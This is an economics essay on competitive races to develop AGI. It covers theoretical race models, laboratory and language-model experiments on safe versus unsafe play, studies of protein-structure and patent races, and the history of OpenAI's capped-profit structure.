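In Gan's model, nothing would change if the prize, the losers' rewards and the loss from a catastrophe all became ten times as large, because the loss from a month's delay and the value of survival would both grow tenfold. If only the losers' part grew, so that B was ten times as large and V stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75 percent to below 33 percent.

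In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, enmity is V/(V + D), so it also stays the same if V and D grow in proportion. If V and D start equal and only V grows tenfold, enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the average risk of disaster for two rivals with μ = 0.5 rises from 67 to 82 percent. A larger prize could have this effect on people whose greatest fear is their own death, since the promise of more wealth doesn't make death worse.

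In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, only percentage changes in profit matter, so the size of the market has no effect. The leading firm in the earlier example would stop at the same time, after at most 5.8 years, if both firms' profits were ten times higher. If the firms' market shares became twice as sensitive to which firm had the better product, the limit would rise to 6.8 years and the total risk from 20 to about 30 percent.

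A larger market can even make firms stop sooner. In another of their examples, firms develop technology to lower their production costs. When the highest price any customer would pay rises from five to seven times the initial cost, the latest stopping date comes forward by more than half. At nine times, the firms don't develop the technology at all, because they already earn so much on each sale that a further saving would add little, and they would lose everything in a catastrophe.

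Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if they raced, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. If the firms slowed to match it, their profits would grow by 2 percent a year instead. If getting ahead of safety research creates a constant rate of catastrophe, both firms are better off keeping pace with it when that rate is above 2 percent a year, whether they earn $1 billion or $10 billion. At intermediate levels of danger, however, they could end up either racing or keeping pace.

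The size of the prize does matter when rivals' costs don't grow with it. In Loury's model, raising the prize from $100 million to $1 billion makes each of the two firms in the earlier example spend about $125 million instead of $12.3 million, and the average wait for the invention falls from 2.9 years to 0.9. But if researchers and equipment also became ten times as expensive, the wait would go back to 2.9 years. Some of a larger prize for AGI would probably go to higher salaries and chip prices. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a larger prize can't bring in more resources, because the supply is fixed.

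In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fixed cost is the cost of deployment. In Tan's earlier example, D is 10 and the preemption threshold is 1.25, so nobody deploys for a prize of 1. If the prize rises to 10 and D to 100, each side wants to deploy first, because the leader expects to lose 13 but the follower expects to lose 20. If the prize grows gradually, one that is ten times as large at every date passes the threshold sooner.

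Dividing the prize more evenly can cancel this effect. If the follower gets 45 percent, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 12.5, and a prize of 10 no longer justifies deployment. If the two sides split the prize equally, no prize is large enough to make going first worthwhile.

### What a "vast" share would change

A promise that the winner will get a vast share of future wealth can make the prize large compared with the cost of research, which attracts money and brings AGI sooner. It can also widen the gap between the rewards for first and second place, which makes rivals less willing to wait and more willing to take risks.

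The first effect may weaken as the prize grows. A company that expects to gain a thousand times what AGI costs to build isn't held back much by the cost, and in Tan's model it is already well past the point where deploying first is worthwhile. In Loury's model, firms would keep spending more, but real companies can run short of chips, electricity and skilled people. The gap between winner and loser still affects how companies use the resources they have.

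These models also assume that ten times the reward is ten times as good, which is doubtful for personal wealth. One percent of a $100 trillion windfall is $1 trillion, and a founder who wanted money to spend would hardly care whether they got $1 trillion or $99 trillion. Promising the losers 1 percent might remove most of that founder's reason to race. But a founder who wanted to decide how the world uses AGI might see 1 percent as worth almost nothing, however large the total was.

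## Laboratory experiments on racing

Economists have tested the theory of patent races since the 1980s by paying people to take part in small ones. In *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, Isaac and Reynolds (1988) had subjects decide how much to spend on research whose success depended partly on luck. Larger groups spent more in total, and typical spending was close to the theoretical prediction. In *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets*, Isaac and Reynolds (1992) had subjects play sellers who could do research to lower their production costs. Four competing sellers did more research in total than a monopolist and lowered their prices much faster when their costs fell.

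### Do followers give up?

Some race models predict that a firm that falls behind will stop spending. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested this with 94 people in Montreal. Two players raced to 16 points. In each round a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both bought points, each got an extra point for free, to represent what firms learn from each other's research. The winner received 20 units, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied split the prize.

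In theory, tied players should each buy two points every round. Once the gap reaches two points, the follower should stop buying and the leader should slow to one point a round. The table shows what players did.

| Gap in points | Followers who bought nothing | Followers who bought two points | Leaders who bought two points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
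| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers gave up, but later than theory predicts. When they were five or more points behind, they bought nothing 94 percent of the time. Most of what they spent before that was wasted, since players who started a race ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

In the longer races, theory predicts no waste if one player starts two points ahead, but the players wasted 20 percent of what they could have earned together. Players who started level wasted 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent, perhaps because one of them often pulled ahead and the two then competed less hard. A head start therefore reduced waste by much less than the theory predicts. Play was closer to the theory in the second half of each session, after the players had practised in several races, but AI companies will not get to practise the race to AGI.

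The evidence on who tries hardest is mixed. Daniel Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower. Leaders in his experiment invested no more than close followers, and investment mostly didn't change with the gap as the model predicted. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. Investment was highest when rivals were close, and in most races one firm eventually held a secure lead. Kassab and Xie's players also tried hardest when they were level.

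Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Damiano Silipo in which rivals could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more willing to cooperate than players who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the RAND model, in which countries find it easier to keep an agreement while AGI is far away. In an experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition left level rivals with less profit. Those rivals responded by investing more, while laggards invested less.

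### Spending more than the prize justifies

Many contest experiments are simpler than a patent race. Each unit a player spends buys one lottery ticket, and one ticket wins the prize. This is Loury's race with a discount rate of zero and a discovery rate proportional to spending, so nobody gains anything from an earlier discovery. In theory, each of n players should spend

(n − 1)V / n²

For a prize of 100, that is 25 each with two players and about 19 each with four.

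People usually spend much more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that the median overspending in the experiments he reviewed was 72 percent. At that rate, two players competing for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 86, and four would spend 129.

Sheremeta lists several possible explanations: people make mistakes, misjudge probabilities, care how their earnings compare with others', and may enjoy winning for its own sake. Experimenters can test for the last motive by offering a prize of zero and seeing who still pays to compete. In *Contests with network-based externalities*, Boosey and Brown ran contests in which one player's victory also helped or harmed some of the losers. Spending changed with these effects as their model predicted, but was considerably higher than predicted throughout. They suggest that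 people enjoy winning to different degrees.

Why players overspend matters for any plan to share the prize. Suppose two players compete for 100 and each spends 43. A new rule then gives the winner 60 and the loser 40, so only 20 depends on winning. If players overspend because they misjudge their chances, and still spend 72 percent too much, each will now spend about 9. But if they overspend because victory itself is worth another 72 to them, each will still spend 23. Sharing the money would then remove only about half of the spending, because it doesn't reduce the pleasure of winning. That pleasure may be unusually strong in people who choose to found AI companies.

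Overspending also depends on the type of contest. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers lottery contests, auctions in which every bidder pays and the highest bid always wins, and tournaments that rank people by performance. Overspending is less consistent in tournaments and in auctions with only two bidders. Armstrong's model is closer to such an auction than to a lottery, because the team with the highest score always wins.

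Sheremeta notes in a later review that most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers spending hold up even where people spend too much. One is the "discouragement effect", in which people make less effort when they are unequally matched. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change in spending better than the amount people will spend. Sheremeta also found that subjects overspent less when they earned their starting money than when the experimenter gave it to them. It is unclear which group an executive spending investors' money resembles more.

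### An AI race for two pounds

In patent-race experiments, a reckless player can waste money but can't cause an accident. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds the risk of an accident. It analyses 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, a player chose a safe move, which advanced the company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. The unsafe move also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

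The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything she had earned in the race. Her risk was proportional to how often she had acted unsafely, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players who tied shared the prize and each faced their own risk of a setback, while losers faced none.

The table shows one player's expected earnings, in units, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

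| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, a player does better by playing unsafe whether the rival plays safe or unsafe, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the other, as in a coordination game.

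Participants chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent levels. They expected more caution at 90 percent but found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and its difference from the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the paper's regressions.

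A model reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) predicts a much sharper response to risk than people showed. Players in the model tend to copy whatever earns more. With strong copying, the model predicts about 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. It comes close to the human results only if players choose largely at random.

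But ignoring the difference between 60 and 90 percent makes some sense, because a player could win while taking far less than the maximum risk. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds puts a player half a step ahead at the finish. Even in the 90 percent group, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and making it earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

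Participants' attitudes to risk mattered even less. Before the race, each chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, and this choice did not predict how they raced. A cautious person may therefore take risks in a race, and replacing a bold executive with a cautious one might change less than people expect.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

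The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. For example, a player who was unsafe half the time after a safe move would be unsafe about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Part of this link may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. After adjusting for such differences, the link is weaker and could be due to chance.

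The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The researchers looked for an effect of falling behind only after their planned comparisons had failed, and the effect depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table uses the paper's fullest regression to show how the odds of an unsafe move change when a player is one step further behind.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
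| --- | --- |
| Both players safe | 34% higher |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 16% lower |
| Both players unsafe | 19% lower |

The 34 percent figure is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler regression that ignores these combinations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe moves. That could be because unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to get ahead.

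The rules also give a player who is behind a financial reason to be unsafe. An unsafe move pays more immediately, and its risk counts only if the player catches up. In the 90 percent group, a player can even earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who makes one safe move and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units, compared with an expected 7 from a tie. Falling behind in the race to AGI would not protect a company from risk in this way.

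Followers in the patent race saved money by giving up, whereas a laggard in this game saves nothing by being careful. Falling behind could therefore reduce spending and increase recklessness. The paper cites earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got more of the reward. Those experiments are more direct evidence about the size of the winner's share, which the AI race held fixed. Every player in the AI race also had a rival, so the results can't separate the effect of competition from that of the higher pay for each unsafe move.

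### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Five were small, cheap models. The table shows how often players made unsafe moves in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
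| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The averages don't show how differently the models behaved. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so it responded to risk more sharply than people did. GPT-5-nano was rarely unsafe at any level. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done.

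People also varied more than any one model did. A computer sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. Several copies of one model would therefore be a poor substitute for a group of rival executives, who might each respond differently to the same news.

Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised the model's unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own risk attitudes had far less effect on their play, and those who had chosen the riskiest gambles played much like those who had chosen the safest.

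It is also unclear how well language models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the story around the same rules, the share of its moves that were unsafe varied from zero to about a third. They didn't give this full test to the seven models in the comparison, so those models may understand the game better.

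In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When its instructions encouraged risk, it made more unsafe moves when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano, without such instructions, made unsafe moves about 85 percent of the time in any position. These results offer little support for a general rule that falling behind makes a competitor reckless.

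### Adding a shared catastrophe

In both versions of the AI race, a setback harms only the player who suffers it. A small change to the game could test what people do when one player's accident would ruin both.

Suppose two people each earn £10 by doing a task and then race for another £10. At the start, each chooses to be safe or unsafe for the whole race. An unsafe player beats a safe one, and the runner-up gets a share S of the prize. Two players who make the same choice share the prize. If the winner was unsafe, there is a chance p that both players lose everything, including the £10 they earned from the task.

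If the rival is unsafe, being unsafe too is worth £15 × (1 − p) on average, and being safe is worth (£10 + £10 × S) × (1 − p). The unsafe choice is better whenever S is less than half, whatever p is. David Tan makes this point about shared losses, and the experiment turns it into a game played for money. If the rival is safe, in theory the better choice depends on p. With S = 0, the unsafe choice is better only when p is below 25 percent. Giving the runner-up a quarter of the prize lowers that limit to 14 percent.

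The experimenter could have a computer play the rival and tell participants in advance what it will do. Theory predicts that people facing an unsafe rival will be equally reckless whether the risk of disaster is 10 percent or 50 percent. If they became more careful as the risk grew, that would suggest that people hold back for fear of a shared disaster even when doing so cannot prevent it. If they stayed reckless until the runner-up's share of the prize approached half, that would be evidence for dividing the prize more evenly.

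The experiment would show whether people follow the reasoning in these models when the sums are small and the rules are clear. But losing £20 is not much like losing one's life, and a company's board, unlike the participants, has advisers and months to decide.

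## Statistical studies of past innovation races

Scientists race for their careers and companies for their profits, whereas volunteers in laboratory experiments compete for a few pounds. Scientists and companies also leave records that researchers can study years later. These records help test whether racing makes the work worse and, separately, whether rivals spend more than they should.

### Racing to publish a protein

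To work out a protein's shape, a structural biologist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model from the resulting pattern. Journals require her to upload the model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every model's quality in the same way. Two teams that study the same protein are looking for the same answer, and the one that publishes first gets more of the credit.

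Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to test whether scientists rush their most important work. A scientist who takes longer produces a better model of a protein but gives rivals more time to publish first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so we would expect scientists to rush those most.

The test required a measure of how promising a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Hill and Stein predicted each paper's citations over three years from facts known in advance, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They didn't use actual citations because scientists may cite a paper for its quality or its famous author. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citations, so it is a rough measure.

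The quality measure combines three of the archive's scores. The first is the resolution of the X-ray data, which is like the sharpness of a photograph. The second is how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third is the share of the protein chain that bends at implausible angles.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. About 10 percent of the promising proteins were in a race detectable in the archive, compared with 6 percent of the others. The work usually took about 22 months, and scientists finished the promising proteins two and a half months sooner than the others. The structures of the promising proteins were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to put an average structure below about three quarters of the rest.

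### Is competition the cause?

Hill and Stein considered two other explanations for the quality gap. One is that promising proteins are harder to solve. Large proteins usually are, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. The other is that careless scientists choose promising proteins. Among projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

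The best evidence comes from scientists who had less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. On unpromising proteins, the genomics groups and the other scientists did work of about the same quality. From the least to the most promising proteins, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations among the other scientists but only 0.26 among the genomics groups. The genomics groups spent more time on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while the other scientists spent less.

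Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. This is right if the extra difficulty of solving promising proteins is the same for both groups. It may not be exactly the same, because the genomics groups chose smaller and less studied proteins. The genomics groups may also care a little about credit, in which case 0.4 is too low an estimate of the effect of competition.

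A more direct comparison gives weaker evidence that racing lowers quality. Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others but were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and many who feared a rival never had one. They therefore also compared proteins from other species with human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. The estimates imply that this extra competition made the work about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This comparison is valid only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that lowers quality.

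Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine a project that almost certainly had no rival said they would take 17 months to finish, while those told to imagine one that almost certainly did said 11. The score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower in the second group. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or they may be able to work much faster without giving up much care. In a larger survey across several scientific fields, competition also shortened planned work in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

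### The cost of doing it again

A poor structure can still show roughly what a protein does, but it may be useless for designing a drug. By one published standard for drug design, about 35 percent of the competing scientists' structures were too low in resolution. Drug developers also made more use of proteins with good structures, although they may have worked harder to get good structures of the proteins they cared about.

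Other scientists later made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal because the rushed work gave them little to build on. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful scientist needs a year to produce a good structure. If she rushes and produces a poor one in six months, a second scientist still needs a year to produce the good one, so the two scientists spend 18 months on work that should have taken 12.

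Hill and Stein estimate that solving structures again to fix poor work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They multiplied the number of structures that scientists had solved again by the cost of solving one, about $120,000 in their main estimate. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeats were meant to fix poor work. On average, the best version of a structure arrived 4.1 years after the first, so rushing could delay research that depended on the structure.

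The field once had an informal rule against this kind of race. If a scientist announced that she had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left her to determine its structure. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

### What the runner-up loses

Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much a team loses when a rival publishes first in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. The archive of protein structures keeps each one secret until about the time of publication, so they could identify 1,611 races in which teams had finished the same protein without seeing each other's results. The order of finish was hard to predict, and little-known laboratories sometimes beat famous ones, so the difference in rewards between winners and losers is mostly an effect of coming first.

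The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, so the runner-up's share, S, was about 44 percent of the two papers' citations, compared with zero in a winner-take-all race. The losers' later papers also received 20 percent fewer citations, and the effect was about twice as large for novices as for experienced scientists.

The scientists themselves expected to lose far more. The table compares the average answers of 822 structural biologists with the archive's records.

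| | Scientists' estimate | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a rival publishes first while a paper is under review | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

A scientist who believes these estimates expects to lose about 16 percent of a paper's citations to the risk of being second (27 percent of 59 percent). Based on the records, the expected loss is about 0.6 percent. Some respondents may have been thinking of defeats earlier in a project, which can be worse because editors of top journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival has published. But when Hill and Stein compared the answers with the most similar cases in the archive, scientists were still too pessimistic.

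The two studies together suggest that people will rush for a prize that is actually shared if they believe it is close to winner-take-all. The runner-up's share also depended on how well known the laboratories were. An obscure laboratory that lost to a well-known one received 35 percent of the citations, while a well-known laboratory that lost to an obscure one received 54 percent, more than the winner.

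### Do companies respond to their rivals?

In many race models, a firm's best level of spending depends on what its rivals spend. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) looked for this pattern in more than 17 years of internal records from ten large drug companies. The records listed spending on individual research programmes, so they could check whether higher spending by one company on a particular kind of drug went with higher spending by its rivals.

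"Racing to Invest? The Dynamics of Competition in Ethical Drug Discovery" (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) found very little sign that drug companies were racing each other. A company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, and the relationship disappeared after accounting for scientific opportunities that would have attracted every company. Changes in spending weren't related either. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were successful, which suggests that companies learned from each other. If the first success had used up the whole opportunity, a rival's success should have made a company's research less productive.

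Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the most extreme theories of wasteful racing describe the drug industry poorly. They couldn't say whether the companies spent too much or too little, because they had no measure of the drugs' value to society. A weak correlation between rivals' spending also fits some race models. An extra rival makes each firm spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's, and a mixture of the two effects could leave almost no pattern in the data.

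Josh Lerner's 1997 study of companies that made computer disk drives found stronger signs of a race. The company whose drives stored the most data in a given space could take customers from its rivals. Lerner followed the companies' progress through the 1970s and 1980s and found that those behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. This fits Jennifer Reinganum's argument that a leader gains less from a new product because the product would replace some of its existing sales. The result differs from that of the patent-race experiment in Montreal, where players who fell far behind gave up. Each generation of disk drives offered another chance to win, so a company that fell behind had a reason to keep competing.

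### Patent twins

The patent office gives a patent only to the winner, which makes losing firms hard to find. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) identifies them from the office's rejections. In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way to detect events in the heart. Eight months later, Pacesetter applied for a patent that partly overlapped with it, and the examiner refused part of Pacesetter's application. Applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so Pacesetter couldn't have known about the earlier one. Thompson and Kuhn called such pairs "patent twins" and treated them as evidence of a race.

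One study found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were part of patent races. The share was about 16 percent for computers and 5 percent for biotechnology. These figures leave out any race in which a firm gave up before applying for a patent, and they include pairs of firms that didn't know they had a rival.

Two-thirds of the losers still got patents, though narrower ones, and the other third abandoned their applications. To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that had applied within six months of each other, since a chance event such as a lawyer's illness could have decided which applied first. Winners were 11 percent more likely to do further research on the same subject, and they did 14 percent more of it.

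Winning a race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profit. Large firms enter many races and win about as many as they lose, so the results largely cancel out. MIT Sloan (2020), the business school where Thompson worked, reported that firms in patent races spend more on research. But those firms are also larger and apply for more patents, so racing may not be why they spend more.

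Hong (2024) proposes in *Beyond the finish line* that losing a race leads a firm to innovate more than winning does, because of its managers' concerns. This could be true even if the winner does more work on the contested invention, since the loser may put its effort into something else.

### The case that society does too little research

Research on the whole economy points away from overinvestment. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the benefit of new technology American producers kept as profit between 1948 and 2001, instead of passing it on to customers. According to NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, but that share shrank over time, leaving them with about 2.2 percent of the total.

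If the winner's prize is 2.2 percent of an invention's value to society, Loury's model implies that rivals overinvest only if they are very close to success. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the average wait until one of a firm's rivals made the discovery would have to be less than five and a half months. Few industries are likely to be that close, though some races might be.

The 2.2 percent is an average, and investors can expect companies to keep far more. Nordhaus gave the example of a technology sector that makes up 5 percent of the economy and whose productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 percent a year. If its companies kept 90 percent of the gain, their market value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise for American technology companies between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2 percent, the proportional rise would be only about $150 billion. Investors can therefore fund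 a race because they expect profits that the winners never earn.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) tried to separate spillovers from business stealing. They measured how similar American companies were in the technologies they used and in the products they sold. When a company did more research, others with similar technology became more productive, and others with similar products lost market value. They estimated that an extra dollar of research earned a yearly return of about 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the company. *Have R&D spillovers changed?*, an update with data up to 2015, found that the social return had risen from about three times the private return to about four times. These figures already allow for customers taken from rivals, so they are strong evidence that the average company does too little research.

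Charles Jones and John Williams reached a similar conclusion in 1998. They showed that the usual statistical estimates of the return to research, about 30 percent a year, were more likely to be too low than too high. Ordinary investments earned much less, so they calculated that the United States should do at least two to four times as much research as it did. Their later model included duplicated work and business stealing, and the economy still did too little research in most cases. The exceptions required a lot of duplication and a high interest rate.

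Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return on research with a simpler calculation in 2020. If a country stopped all research for one year and its income didn't grow by the usual 1.8 percent, income would be 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that loss is worth 36 percent of a year's income, while the country would have saved only the 2.7 percent of income it spends on research. Each dollar of research therefore yields about $13 in benefits. Some growth has other causes and research takes years to pay off, which lowers the estimate, but Jones and Summers found it hard to get it below $4 even with very cautious assumptions.

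### How one race can waste money in an economy that needs more research

The figure from Jones and Summers is an average over all research spending, so it can be high even when some spending at the margin is wasted. In the earlier example of Loury's model, two firms spend a total of $24.6 million on an invention with an expected value of $87.5 million. Society gets about $3.60 for each dollar they spend, close to the cautious $4. But each firm's last dollar is worth only 22 cents to society, because it mostly moves the prize from one firm to the other. A high average return shows that the research was worth doing, but society might still have gained more if the firms had spent less.

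The estimate by Bloom and his co-authors doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the return on an extra dollar of research. But it is still an average over many companies and projects, and close races may be a small part of the total. Suppose that 10 percent of research takes place in such races, where the last dollar spent returns 20 cents to society, and that the last dollar spent on the other 90 percent returns $4. The average is then $3.62. An economist who saw only that average would correctly recommend more research in general, but couldn't tell that a tenth of it was wasteful.

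In this example, a subsidy for all research would help most of the economy but worsen the waste in the races. A race can also have too many people working on the popular approach and too few on the alternatives, so the same field may need both less duplication and more research.

### How far these races resemble AGI

The race to publish protein structures is the closest match for a race in which speed competes with care. The scientists work in secret on a well-defined problem and expect the first team to get most of the credit. But the archive scores their work objectively, whereas there is no agreed score for the safety of an AGI. A company that cut corners on safety would be harder to catch, so it could be more tempted to do so. On the other hand, a poor protein structure doesn't endanger the scientist who publishes it, while the staff of an AI company could die in a catastrophe they caused.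 That danger might make them more careful, depending on whether they think holding back would prevent the catastrophe.

A rushed protein structure partly harms outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a drug, but other scientists can correct it. If an AGI killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Even a repairable AGI failure could harm outsiders much more than a poor protein structure if the system had already copied itself or damaged something people depended on.

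Drug discovery resembles AI research in that companies learn from their rivals' successes. But the study by Cockburn and Henderson covers only the search for promising drugs, not the patient trials that follow. A drug company can hurry the search without endangering the public, because regulators require those trials before it can sell the drug. An AGI might cause harm during development, before any similar test could prevent it.

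A company that falls behind in disk drives or today's AI models can try again with the next release. That would change for AI if the first company to reach AGI could stop its rivals from catching up. Patent races are less decisive than a race to AGI could be, because most losers still get a narrower patent and large firms win some races and lose others.

The estimates of social returns don't include a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose an extra $1 billion of AI research brings society $4 billion in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of $3 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The extra research would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.003 percentage points. No study of drugs, disk drives or proteins could detect an effect that small.

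## What AI companies have been promised and how they have behaved

Founders, staff and investors in companies building AGI expect a vast reward because they own shares, and there is no upper limit on what a share can pay. Nobody has promised them a legal right to part of the far future. OpenAI used to limit what its shares could pay, and its reasons for creating and later removing that limit show how its leaders thought about the prize.

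### The capped prize

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, which had no owners to reward. In 2019 it wanted to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their return (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower caps as it made progress.

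OpenAI's stated aim was for most of the value it created to benefit everyone. In 2019, Altman said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. In the rest of the remark, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Altman defended the cap on investors' returns by saying that no single group of investors should have so much.

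In a 2019 interview that Benzinga recounts, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to make revenue and no idea how it might one day do so. Its first investors were betting on a small chance of an enormous return.

At the same time, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first.

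### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025, Altman told staff in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that the company would move to ordinary shares. He wrote that the profit cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies. He also wrote that people wanted far more AI than OpenAI could supply, and that meeting that demand would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

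Altman's first reason is puzzling on its own, because if many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn enough for the caps to matter, and investors should have less reason to want them gone. One possible explanation is that even ordinary success could bring some investors to their caps. Parmy Olson noted in a Bloomberg column on Advisor Perspectives that OpenAI's $300 billion valuation might have put its earliest investors close to 100 times their money. She expected the change to pressure OpenAI to release systems faster and with less caution.

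The need to raise money is a better reason for removing the caps, but it applies only to new investors. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI could have sold new shares without caps and kept the caps on existing investments.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor (2025), *Built to benefit everyone*, an announcement by the chair of OpenAI's board. The Foundation will get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 percent, which left 47 percent for staff and other investors.

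Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion. The table uses his figure to compare the two arrangements, in billions of dollars. It assumes investors and staff would have been paid first under the caps, and it leaves out later share sales and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total profit | Investors and staff, with caps | Nonprofit, with caps | Investors and staff, ordinary shares | Foundation, ordinary shares |
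| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 272 | 728 | 740 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 272 | 9,728 | 7,400 | 2,600 |

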